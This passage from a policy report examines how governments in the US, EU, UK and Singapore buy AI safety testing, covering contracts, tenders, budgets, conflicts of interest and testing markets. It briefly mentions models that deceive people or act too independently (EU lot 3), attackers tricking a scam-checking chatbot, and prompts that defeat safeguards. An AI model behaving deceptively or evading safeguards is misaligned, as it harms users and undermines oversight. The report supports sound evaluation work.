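A first-time contractor needs an active registration in SAM.gov, the federal contracting system, before NIST will consider its quotation. NIST warned that registering can take several weeks, so a firm that waits until it sees a suitable request could miss the deadline. Even replying to a sources-sought notice takes unpaid work. NIST allowed replies of up to 15 pages and wanted more detail than a standard company profile, and in March 2025 it gave firms ten days to respond.

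The experience requirement may be a bigger obstacle. Firms that haven't worked on frontier models can't meet it, and much of that work comes from the AI developers whose models the centre tests. New firms can avoid the requirement by working as subcontractors, but the larger contractor then controls the relationship with the centre.

The process is slow. SecureBio's agreement came nine months after the deadline for replies to the first notice, and its first order came two months later. In early 2024, the UK institute's suppliers completed contracts in less time than NIST took to make an award after its April 2025 announcement. NIST's method was fairer, because any qualified organisation could compete, but a start-up with six months of cash could have closed before it earned anything.

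### Changes of leadership in 2026

The centre changed directors repeatedly in 2026. In April it hired a director and fired him within days, according to AP. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then became acting director as well. The replacement was presumably Chris Fall, whom NIST described as the director when it announced the new access agreements in May.

Around the time of the April firing, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. This account comes from The Information, as reported by Reuters in a story carried by CNA. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce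 Department. In November, former officials described a looser, informal reporting arrangement to AP, so it's unclear how much of the plan had gone ahead.

The change of name from CAISI to CAISSI probably matters least to suppliers, because their agreements are with NIST, which stayed the same through both of the centre's name changes. The chemical and biological competition began when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute and ended when it was called CAISI.

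Changes of director are more disruptive. A company earns revenue under a basic ordering agreement only when someone at the centre decides what to test and requests an order, and a new director may have different priorities. NIST had until 17 August 2026 to decide whether to extend the five agreements, at a time when the centre was having trouble keeping a director. An acting director who also runs NIST might easily have postponed new orders.

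By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations. The halt affects suppliers as well as the public. A small firm can use a published government evaluation to show other customers what it contributed, and testers elsewhere can learn from the method. A supplier still gets paid for an unpublished evaluation, but the work does much less for its reputation.

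Critics told AP that the centre might alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. This would also hurt suppliers, because an independent tester's results have little value if people suspect that politicians edit them. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. If both happened, a supplier might have a better-funded customer whose findings were less trusted.

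### Executive Order 14409, the Super Intelligence Force and the House bill

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 may move some demand away from the centre. It calls for a classified process to measure advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standards and decides which models meet them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The government then asks developers for early access to those models. The NSA might therefore become the most important customer for a company that writes cyber tests, and the company would then have to work with classified material. The process covers only cyber capabilities, so the centre's chemical and biological work would be largely unaffected.

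Mingyan Liu, who wrote the federation's paper, objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. Their advantages over commercial testers are that they already have secure buildings and technical staff, and that they do not depend on money from AI developers because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. But the proposal would also give a few established institutions work that start-ups might otherwise have won, and the centres' assessments would be only partly independent because they depend on the Defense Department for money.

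The order also creates a group of "trusted partners", which get new models before the public. The government has published no criteria for choosing them. A testing firm would benefit from early access because it could prepare evaluations before release, but it can't tell whether it would qualify. Liu wants NIST to write the criteria, with advice from the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency.

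Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its task is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, and its efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the War Department's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

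The announcement did not mention a purchasing budget, so the Force is unlikely to become a customer, but it could influence who buys. Its named leaders include people from the intelligence agencies and the War Department, which have far more money than NIST, but nobody from the Commerce Department. If the intelligence agencies and the War Department take over more of the testing, total spending could rise while the centre's share falls. Large defence contractors would be better placed to benefit than most of the specialists that have worked for safety institutes.

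The House bill would do more to make the centre a dependable customer by giving it a basis in law and a stronger claim on future budgets. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported authorising more than the proposed $20 million a year. The bill would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire matters to suppliers. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, offered an amendment to remove the cap but also withdrew that, according to Roll Call, because nobody yet knew the right number. If Congress raised the budget but kept the cap, the centre would have more money than it could spend on its own experts and would probably buy more from outside. Removing the cap would let it hire people who could write the tests themselves.

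## The European Commission's €9 million tender

The European AI Office put much of its outside testing work into a single tender in 2025. Its budget of about €9 million was roughly one and a half times the value of DSIT's contract with Rethink Priorities. The UK institute had spread similar work over more than 20 contracts, and the US centre's traceable orders totalled little more than $1 million. The AI Office is also a regulator, so it could use a contractor's test results in a case against a model's developer.

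### The six lots and their winners

In its contract notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (2025), the European Commission divided the tender into six lots. The first five each cover one type of risk. Lot 1 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and lot 2 covers the use of AI in cyber attacks. Lot 3 covers loss of control, which includes models that deceive people or act too independently. Lot 4 covers harmful manipulation, such as deceptive advice. Lot 5 covers sociotechnical risks such as discrimination and threats to free speech, which can build up when very many people use a model. Lot 6 is for software to test AI agents.

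*Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists a budget for each of the six lots. SamuelK works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts. The budgets add up to €9,080,000, the total that the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported before the Commission invited bids. A copy of the July notice on the Romanian procurement site licitatia.ro, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), gives €9,330,000. The Commission may have added €250,000 in the meantime, but it is unclear which lot received it.

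The Commission published the notice on 10 July 2025 and set a deadline of 25 August, which gave bidders 46 days, mostly in the summer holidays. Two lead contractors have since announced that they won.

FAR.AI leads the group that won lot 1, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which also writes biological tests for the US centre, and SaferAI, which reviewed the UK institute's risk methods. The group's three subcontractors are GovAI, which researches AI policy; Nemesys Insights, which specialises in CBRN threats; and Equistamp, which builds evaluations.

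Technopolis Group, a policy research consultancy, won lot 5 and announced it in *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). It is working with TNO, a large Dutch research organisation, and with Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

Neither announcement gives the signed price or the number of bids, so the table shows the budgets announced before bidding, which may differ from the contract values. The Commission reports signed prices and bid counts in award notices on Tenders Electronic Daily, the EU's procurement register. A dash marks a lot whose lead contractor does not appear to have announced its win.

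| Lot | Subject | Announced budget | Lead contractor | Term |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN | €1,800,000 | FAR.AI | Three years |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2,000,000 | – | – |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1,800,000 | – | – |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1,200,000 | – | – |
| 5 | Sociotechnical | €1,200,000 | Technopolis Group | January 2026 to end of 2028 |
| 6 | Agentic evaluation interface | €1,080,000 | – | – |

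These are small sums for the number of organisations involved. Lot 1 averages €600,000 a year, or €100,000 for each of the six organisations if they share it equally. At the Institute for Progress's rate for technical staff, lot 1 would pay for about two people. FAR.AI will also earn some income from lot 4 as a red-teaming subcontractor.

### From a risk model to a test

The contractors for the first five lots have similar tasks, though the amount of each varies by lot. They first hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, a set of scenarios and thresholds. A threshold is the point at which a risk becomes serious enough to call for action.

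As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 criminal groups each attempt a certain kind of cyber attack once a year, 2 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victims €1 million. The expected damage is 1,000 × 0.02 × €1 million, or €20 million a year. If an AI model raised the success rate to 2.5 per cent, the expected damage would be €25 million. A workshop that set the threshold at €5 million of extra damage a year would therefore need a test that can detect a rise of half a percentage point in the success rate.

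An uplift study could hardly do that directly. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect), it would need about 14,000 people in each group. The UK institute's planned uplift studies have an average of 200. Evaluators instead have to measure something easier, such as how often people complete one step of an attack, and use the risk model to estimate what the result means for real attacks. If that link in the model is wrong, the estimate can be misleading even when the test is well run.

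Each contractor then develops new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". Secrecy helps keep the questions out of developers' training data, but it also prevents outside scientists from checking the tests for errors, so the AI Office needs enough expertise to check them itself. The office has some of this expertise. In July 2025, it was one of three members of an international network of safety institutes that ran the tests of AI agents for a joint exercise on cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

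The Commission also wants contractors to fit existing public evaluations into the new risk framework. This is cheaper than writing everything from scratch and lets the AI Office compare its results with those of other testers. For lot 1, SecureBio will adapt its Virology Capabilities Test and its other existing evaluations, write custom tests for threats they don't cover, and run studies that compare models' scores with those of human experts.

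The remaining tasks are to produce a standard procedure and report template for risk assessments, give regular briefings on new models and incidents, and carry out complex evaluations on demand, including red teaming and uplift studies. Suppliers can't easily plan staffing for the on-demand work, because the AI Office may want very little of it for months and then a lot at once when a developer releases a model or the Office opens an investigation.

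The contractor for lot 6 supplies software, support for cloud computing and a method for running many kinds of benchmark. The software has to handle agents that take a long series of actions, for example in a web browser. The tests from the other lots will presumably run on it, so a delay in lot 6 could hold up all of them. Because the Commission divided the tender, the AI Office has to make six contractors' work fit together.

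### Evidence that could support a fine

The Commission based the tender on three articles of the AI Act. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor whether providers of general-purpose models comply with the law. Article 92 lets the Office itself evaluate a model, and Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.

The law requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. If a contractor's test showed that a model gave substantial help with a biological weapon, the Commission would still have to show that the provider had failed in one of those duties to establish an offence. It could also ask for changes under Article 93 and fine a provider that ignored the request. It can also fine providers for giving it false information.

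The model's provider can contest the evidence. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply before issuing a fine, and the Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the amount. The provider's lawyers could ask which version of the model the contractor tested, whether the software worked properly and why the Commission chose that threshold.

This makes the work more demanding than similar work for the UK institute, which can only advise. A European contractor needs to keep its prompts, settings and results so that someone else can repeat the test years later. The standard procedure and report template also help with this. Test questions are harder to keep secret in a legal dispute, because a company can't easily answer a finding based on questions it has never seen. The Commission might have to disclose part of a private test and then pay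 for a replacement.

The Commission can also demand a provider's own documents under Article 91, and these may show more directly than the contractors' tests whether the company did what the law requires. The tests will probably matter most where the documents are incomplete or the AI Office doubts the provider's account of what its model can do.

### Conflicts of interest, confidentiality and ownership

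The Financial Regulation bars the Commission from awarding a contract to a bidder whose other professional interests may harm its performance of that contract. If a bidder has AI developers among its clients, the Commission has to judge whether its other work would make it less objective or less able to perform the contract, rather than exclude it automatically.

The Commission has been criticised for judging bidders' conflicts of interest too leniently. In 2020, it hired the asset manager BlackRock to study how EU banking rules should treat environmental risks. The European Ombudsman concluded that the Commission should have looked more rigorously at BlackRock's interest in those rules.

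After the award, the Commission's standard service contract requires the contractor to prevent conflicts of interest, report any that arise and act to resolve them. The contractor may use confidential information only to perform the contract and needs written permission to share it. The AI Act also requires everyone involved in applying it to protect trade secrets and source code. Individual contracts can add to the standard terms, and contracts for private tests of dangerous capabilities probably do.

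The standard contract gives the EU ownership of the results, including the rights to newly created material. Anything the contractor already owned stays its property, and the EU gets a licence to use it. SecureBio could therefore expect to keep the Virology Capabilities Test and continue to offer it to other customers. New questions it writes for the Commission would belong to the EU, and changes to the old test might too. A contractor would be wise to record what it brought to the project.

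These ownership terms look stricter than those in Faculty's order form with the UK institute, which let the company reuse its work unless the institute reasonably objected. Because lot 1 has only €600,000 a year to cover the cost of new tests, the terms favour organisations that already have a stock of tests or receive donations.

### Contractors that also work for developers

Many specialist testers work for developers because that is how they get access to frontier models. For example, OpenAI's safety report on ChatGPT Agent, published a month before the Commission's deadline, included results from SecureBio's tests. This work made SecureBio a stronger candidate for lot 1, but it also created a relationship with a company the AI Office supervises.

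A tester that hopes for more work from a developer might hesitate to report a serious failing. It also learns what the Commission's private tests contain and could let this influence its advice to the developer, even unintentionally. If the AI Office questions a safety assessment that the tester did for the developer, the tester can't impartially review its own work.

The AI Office could refuse to hire anyone with developer clients. University groups and policy consultancies could still bid, but many of the people who know how to test frontier models could not. The small budgets make this option worse, since a specialist forced to choose could easily choose developers instead. A more practical rule would bar contractors from any case that involves a recent client and keep staff who handle private tests away from developer projects. A ten-person organisation would find it hard to separate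 its staff this way.

The AI Act sets a stricter standard for experts appointed to carry out an Article 92 evaluation on the Commission's behalf, who must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. A contractor that tests models for a developer might therefore be allowed to write the Commission's tests but not to run them in a formal evaluation as an appointed expert. The AI Office could have its own staff run them, or appoint members of its scientific panel. It isn't clear whether the on-demand red teaming in the tender would count as work by appointed experts, and a developer facing a fine would have reason to argue that it does.

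The Commission has been considering similar questions about the evaluators that developers hire. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about those evaluators' qualifications and independence. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office sought experts' views on "embedded evaluations", presumably meaning evaluations by outsiders who work inside a developer's company. The same few organisations could do that work and bid for Commission contracts. If developers rely more on outside evaluators, the AI Office may have more trouble finding contractors with no ties to the companies it regulates.

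### Bidders from outside the EU

Companies from the EU can bid for Commission contracts, and so can those from countries with a suitable procurement agreement. Britain and the United States belong to the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, although it doesn't cover every service. The Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, funded this tender, as Werner (2025) reported in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. The programme's rules allow further restrictions for security reasons.

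A reader asked whether the tender was open to organisations from outside the EU, and SamuelK replied that it seemed to be, depending on the country. He quoted an AI-generated summary of the tender documents. According to the summary, subcontractors were exempt from the access rules but still had to pass checks on sanctions and exclusion. The summary is weak evidence, but it fits the Commission's usual practice. The Commission also warns bidders not to use subcontracting to get around the access rules.

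The outcome for lot 1 is better evidence. FAR.AI and SecureBio, both American organisations, are full partners in the winning group. Either may have signed through a European entity, since their announcements don't name the legal parties. Being American did not keep them out of the work, even though it concerns weapons of mass destruction.

SecureBio's announcement describes GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as members of the consortium, while FAR.AI calls them subcontractors. FAR.AI leads the group, so its description is probably more precise. The Commission normally holds all partners in a joint bid responsible for the whole contract, so it could turn to SaferAI if FAR.AI failed to deliver. A subcontractor has obligations only to the contractor that hired it, which protects a small firm from large liabilities but gives it less influence over the project and no direct claim on the Commission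 for payment.

### Whether consortia help small specialists

SamuelK argued that small AI safety organisations were missing out on EU contracts because they did not apply. In his experience, the same consultancies won because they knew the paperwork, whether or not they understood AI. He advised organisations with fewer than 15 people to find a partner and thought those with 15 to 50 might manage alone. He said bidders needed at least one substantial past project. His company sells help with bids, so he had an interest in encouraging people to apply, but he offered this help for free.

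Lot 1 supports his case for joint bids. All three members of the group are non-profits, the leader was founded in 2022, and none is a large consultancy. SecureBio has expertise in biology, SaferAI in risk modelling and FAR.AI in attacking models' safeguards. It isn't obvious that any of them could have covered the whole lot alone.

Critics reply that joint bids favour established contractors, who have the staff to assemble a team and write the proposal, and can add a few specialists to make the bid more convincing. Consultancy.eu's *EC selects Capgemini, Airbus Protect, PwC and Nviso to secure European institutions* (2025) describes a similar case in ordinary cybersecurity, where one group of four companies won all three lots of a four-year contract to protect 71 EU institutions and agencies. Small firms can work under such a group, but the group chooses which ones and sets their pay.

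Technopolis fits this reply better than FAR.AI. It had already helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice for general-purpose models, so it knew the customer and the subject. However, lot 5 covers law and society as well as software, and a consultancy that knows the code of practice is a sensible choice for it. Technopolis's team also includes Algorithm Audit, a small Dutch non-profit that might not have won the lot alone.

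Dividing the tender into lots may have helped small bidders as much as bidding in consortia did. The Financial Regulation normally bars the Commission from requiring bidders to have a yearly turnover of more than twice a contract's annual value. For lot 1, worth €600,000 a year, the limit would be €1.2 million. If the Commission had offered the whole €9.08 million as one three-year contract, it could have required about €6 million. Partners can usually combine their turnover to meet the requirement, so organisations well below €1.2 million could qualify together.

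A newcomer still had to find partners in time. SamuelK's company scheduled a webinar for 18 August, a week before the deadline, where bidders could ask questions and meet possible partners. That left very little time to agree on roles and prices and write a bid. Groups whose members already knew each other had a large advantage, and the people who test frontier models are a small community. The Commission also classed the tender as "evaluation consultancy services", a category that policy consultants are more likely to watch than AI engineers are.

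On this evidence, consortia widened access for specialists who already had good contacts and some government experience. It is less clear that they helped newcomers. The two lots with known winners account for a third of the announced budget, so the other four could change this conclusion. If large consultancies lead most of those, lot 1 would look like an exception.

### The first enforcement steps in 2026

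The project started in January 2026, which gave the contractors about seven months before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. They do not appear to have published any risk models or tests from the project. Because the new tests are meant to stay private, outsiders can infer little about the contractors' progress from the lack of publications, but they also cannot judge whether the money was well spent.

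The AI Office began by requesting information rather than testing models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Mondaq reported that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data, where the tender's tests would be of little use.

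The first set could lead to work for the contractors, because if a developer's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can open its own evaluation under Article 92, which would require tests, software to run them and perhaps red-teamers. Several such evaluations at once could quickly use up the on-demand part of the contracts. The €9 million has to last until about the end of 2028. The Digital Europe Programme ends in 2027, so any follow-up contracts will probably depend on the EU's next long-term budget.

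The Commission has given at least one new testing project to public bodies. In July 2026, it adopted the *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's own Joint Research Centre will build a secure platform with simulated environments for testing AI in cybersecurity (European Commission, 2026). The platform is meant to help operators in sectors such as energy, finance and health use AI safely. Its purpose differs from that of lot 2, but both need realistic computer networks for models to attack or defend. The public bodies may buy parts of the platform from private firms. They could also end up with facilities that the AI Office would otherwise have had to rent.

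## Governments that build a testing market instead of buying tests

In the British, American and European purchases, a public body pays for a test and gets the result. A government can also pay for what a private testing market needs, such as reliable measurements and introductions to customers, and leave companies to pay for the tests. Britain is funding a laboratory to improve the measurements, while Singapore has introduced testing firms to organisations that use AI.

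### The UK's Centre for AI Measurement

DSIT's contract with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) for a Centre for AI Measurement runs from April 2026 to March 2030 and is worth £10.5 million before VAT. That is about £2.6 million a year, enough to employ ten researchers on the UK institute's top salary, including overheads.

DSIT gave the laboratory four tasks:

- set up a centre of excellence to speed up the creation of new tools for testing AI systems
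- run research on good practice and performance measures, with a focus on highly capable systems
- help industry to develop, validate and verify products and services for AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for the people who make, use or regulate them
- share knowledge among assurance firms, measurement scientists and partners abroad.

The third task matters most to testing firms. NPL maintains Britain's measurement standards, and a firm that sells scales can have them checked against those standards. If NPL could do something similar for AI tests, customers who can't judge a test themselves would have a reason to trust it. That would make tests easier to sell, but the contract does not provide any customers. The government's main aim is to get more businesses using AI. In NPL's announcement (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan said businesses need trusted tools to deploy AI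 systems "with confidence".

DSIT published its intention to hire NPL directly at 10:39 on 7 January 2026, on the grounds that NPL was the only technically capable supplier, and published the award notice 31 minutes later. Rivals had until 16 January to object, and DSIT signed the contract on 21 January. The justification is convincing for work that needs a national measurement laboratory, but weaker for supporting industry and sharing knowledge, which a university or a standards body could plausibly do. For its older measurement programmes, which NPL and three other laboratories run, DSIT had used a questionnaire on Find a Tender to ask whether other providers could take over all or part of them. Find a Tender lists no such consultation for the AI centre.

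The contract may also have used up most of the money DSIT had set aside for new assurance methods. In September 2025 the department announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for research, pilot projects and prototypes, according to the OECD. The centre is part of that fund, according to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*. If the whole contract comes out of the £11 million, NPL gets 95 per cent, which leaves £500,000 for everyone else. DSIT may have enlarged the fund or paid for part of the centre from another budget, but start-ups hoping for a grant may want to check how much is left.

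Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, offers separate grants to British organisations that create benchmarks and the data for them. Its *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* lists £4.5 million as both the most that applicants can share and the least the agency will invest, provided that enough good applications come in.

### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

Singapore began building its testing market from the customer side. In February 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore and the rest came from eight other places, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). Most of the applications tested were already in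 use, at least by a limited group.

The testers examined whole applications, such as a chatbot connected to a company's documents, not just the language models inside them.

| Organisation | Application | Tester | A main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi General Hospital | Summaries of medical reports | SoftServe | Wrong facts or follow-up advice |
| Changi Airport | Chatbot for visitors | Guardrails AI and PRISM Eval | Unsafe content and needless refusals |
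| MIND Interview | Screening of job candidates | Fairly AI | Bias by sex and race |
| Standard Chartered | Draft emails to wealthy clients | PwC | Breaches of the rules on investment advice |
| Checkmate | Fact-checker for suspected scams | Advai | Attackers who trick it into calling a fraud genuine |

At the hospital, SoftServe tested the steps inside the application as well as the final summary. It compared the facts the model extracted with a correct list, then ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines and compared the result with the recommended follow-up. If a recommendation was wrong, the hospital could tell whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guidelines.

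Tests of applications are hard to reuse. Testers ran standard benchmarks on only five of the 17 applications, and in 13 cases they had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Questions about colonoscopy reports can't be used to test an airport's application, whereas a government institute can run the same biology test on every new model. A firm that tests applications therefore sells mostly labour, at least until it has several customers in the same industry.

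### What the pilot showed about price and demand

AI Verify Foundation published no fees, and at least some testers worked for nothing. Its guide to the scheme that followed, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), warns applicants that a tester may want to earn money from the exercise, particularly if it has already done one "for free in the pilot or sandbox".

Many tests took 50 to 100 staff hours over two to four weeks, counting both the tester's and the customer's staff, although a few took hundreds. At the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 a year for a technical employee, and 2,000 working hours a year, 50 to 100 hours would cost roughly $9,000 to $18,000. DSIT paid about that much every week under the cheapest of its early direct awards, which went to Turing Innovations.

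However, most testers used only a few hundred test cases. If an application fails once in every 100 answers, a tester who tries 300 independently chosen prompts has a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing at least one failure. If it fails once in every 1,000 answers, which may still matter a great deal to a hospital or a bank, the chance falls to 26 per cent.

Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, made a similar point in the pilot report, writing that about 10,000 prompts are needed to catch a failure that occurs 0.01 per cent of the time with 99.99 per cent confidence. The correct number is about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts would catch the failure only 63 per cent of the time. Two of the testers, PRISM Eval and Verify AI, did run tens or even hundreds of thousands of cases. Sending that many prompts is cheap enough, but someone has to judge the answers. Most testers used another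 language model for this, and human experts then had to check its judgments. The hours in the pilot are therefore a poor guide to the price of a test that could find rare faults.

The AI Verify Foundation reached no conclusion about what customers would pay, even though one of its three aims was to lay the groundwork for a viable assurance market. Customers that accept a free test may not be willing to pay for one. In the foundation's *What's next?*, Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval complained about "the cost and complexity" of testing, especially for organisations without large security budgets. Participants wanted more training, automated tools, common standards and an accreditation scheme for testers.

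One example from the pilot shows why they wanted standards. Testers often score a summary for "faithfulness" to its source, which can mean either that the source supports everything in the summary or only that nothing in the summary contradicts the source. If a hospital's records don't mention diabetes and the summary describes the patient as diabetic, it fails the stricter measure and passes the looser one, so two testers could correctly give the same application very different scores. NPL's centre could help. In *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, NPL promises more repeatable and comparable ways of assessing AI.

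### From pilot to sandbox

IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. A test lasts up to three months, and an application must add something new to what the organisers know, such as a type of AI or an industry that the pilot did not cover (OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026)). That condition is sensible for research, but it could exclude the repeat business that testing firms need, such as testing an ordinary chatbot for yet another bank.

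The organisers still make introductions, but customers and testers choose each other through "commercial discussions", according to the web version of AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*. In the 2025 guide, the foundation said that it and IMDA were "working towards" paying part of the testers' fees. The money would go to the customer, and one condition would be testing in Singapore. It is unclear whether they have paid any subsidies. Giving the money to customers would let them compare testers, and paying the rest of the fee themselves would give them a reason to ask whether the test is worth it.

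Passing a test in the sandbox does not bring regulatory approval. Regulators can observe, but a participant can keep them out. The lack of a common quality standard has left room for private ones. In May 2026, the non-profit Partnership on AI and Resaro, one of the pilot's testers, promoted a method that rates an application on a five-level scale instead of passing or failing it (TechEdt's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*). Such a scale could make tests easier for customers to compare, but not if several testers each promote their own.

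### The red-teaming challenge and other national institutes

Singapore has also organised tests of the models themselves. In November and December 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, ran an exercise in which more than 350 people from nine countries tested four language models for stereotypes in English and regional languages (Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025)). Here the government helped choose the test and published a report on the findings.

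It is unclear whether IMDA paid the non-profit Humane Intelligence. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* describes a partnership, and in *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) IMDA thanks Humane Intelligence for its "support", along with model developers and partner institutes.

This report has not checked whether the Japanese, Canadian, Australian and South Korean institutes have contracts for outside testing. Any contracts would appear in the four countries' procurement registers, perhaps under the name of a parent body, as in Britain, so the lack of figures is not evidence that these institutes buy nothing. Japan's institute took part in the Singapore challenge, according to the University of Tokyo (2024), but that was a joint exercise, not a purchase of testing.

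### The Sovereign AI programme

A third way Britain supports AI companies is by becoming their first customer. On 2 December 2026 the government announced the first two contracts under its £180 million Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Programme, neither of which is for evaluation (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*). Arondite, a defence technology company, gets £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces swap one AI model for another without replacing the underlying systems. Doubleword gets £2 million to run open-weight models for the government on British infrastructure and make them cheaper to use.

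Testing firms may still get some of the money. One of the programme's first four competitions, launched on 31 August, was for "agent security and resilience testing", in partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre (UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*). The December announcement named no winner for it. The two awards total less than 3 per cent of the programme, and a further round was due to open on 7 December. Arondite's contract could also create some demand for testing, since a military unit that changes models easily has to check each replacement.

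The terms would suit a small testing firm. According to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups*, most contracts should be worth £1 million to £3 million, more than the UK institute paid for most of its research contracts. Companies can get some of the money upfront. They also keep the intellectual property they create, which Faculty's order form with the UK institute did not allow. A firm can then sell its testing software to a bank the next year, though it would still have to keep dangerous test questions secret.

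### Who chooses the test and who sees the result

An institute that buys a test decides which danger to look for, but in Singapore the customers made that decision. Their most common concern was accuracy, followed by compliance with industry rules and by unsafe content. Those priorities are sensible for a hospital or a bank, but neither has much reason to pay to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Governments would still need to buy that kind of test even if the private market grew.

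The two kinds of testing also seem to attract different suppliers. None of the pilot's 16 testers is among the known contractors of the UK institute, the US centre or the European AI Office. One of them, Advai, was a partner of the 2023 taskforce but has no traceable contract. Some skills apply to both kinds of testing, since the methods for breaking a chatbot's safeguards are similar whoever is paying. Private work could perhaps support a red-teaming firm between government contracts, but it could not support a team of virologists.

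An institute that buys tests receives the results and can raise problems with the model's developer. IMDA and the foundation did not ask for the pilot's results, which stayed between the tester and the customer. Banks and hospitals might otherwise have refused to take part. But outsiders can't tell how many serious faults the testers found, or whether anyone fixed them. The published case studies describe methods and difficulties, so a new customer can learn how a tester works but not how well it finds faults. The customer also chooses and pays the tester, which gives the tester a reason to be lenient. Accreditation would help only if the accrediting body checked the quality of the tests and not just the paperwork.

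### Whether customers will keep paying

Demand created by public purchases ends when the contract does. A subsidised introduction could create more lasting demand, because the customer may come back and pay the full price. Five of the pilot's applications were products for other businesses, and their makers have good reason to return because an outside test can reassure buyers. Applications also change whenever the company replaces the underlying model, so old test results soon go out of date.

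However, a customer may be able to do the next test itself. Leigh Bates of PwC wrote in the pilot report that a language model used to judge test answers could go on to monitor the application. A testing firm could charge a subscription for this monitoring, or the customer's own engineers could take it over. The foundation also gives away testing software and a starter kit that covers four common risks, including made-up answers and data leaks. Free tools like these help companies that can't afford a specialist, and they leave specialists with the harder work.

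The foundation does not appear to have published how many participants later paid for another test. Unless a law requires companies to commission audits, that figure would be the best evidence of whether the market can survive without subsidies. Testing firms could supply it without revealing any test results.

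## Security clearance and the handling of dangerous material

A firm that tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon may need government-vetted staff, and vetting can take up much of a short contract. Less sensitive work, such as testing an airport's chatbot, can start once the firm signs a confidentiality agreement.

### Why some tests need cleared people

A good test of dangerous capabilities depends partly on what real attackers can and can't do. Intelligence agencies know some of this and keep it secret to protect their sources. Suppose an agency learns that a group has the ingredients for a toxin but keeps failing at one step. Testers would want to know whether a model can help with that step, but just asking would reveal what the agency knows. The AI Security Institute says one advantage of state-backed evaluators is that they can use national security information.

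Evaluations also need graders who can tell whether a model's answers are right. Governments classify much of nuclear weapon design, so only cleared specialists can grade answers about it. In biology, most of the relevant knowledge is in published papers or held by scientists who have never had a clearance, though collecting it in one place can still be dangerous.

The results of an evaluation can be more sensitive than its questions. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards is useful to criminals until the developer fixes the problem.

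Unreleased models are mostly commercial secrets, not state secrets, so a tester with security clearance still needs the developer's consent to test one. The developer can also demand secure computers or a say over who sees its model, whether or not the testers have clearance.

### British clearance levels

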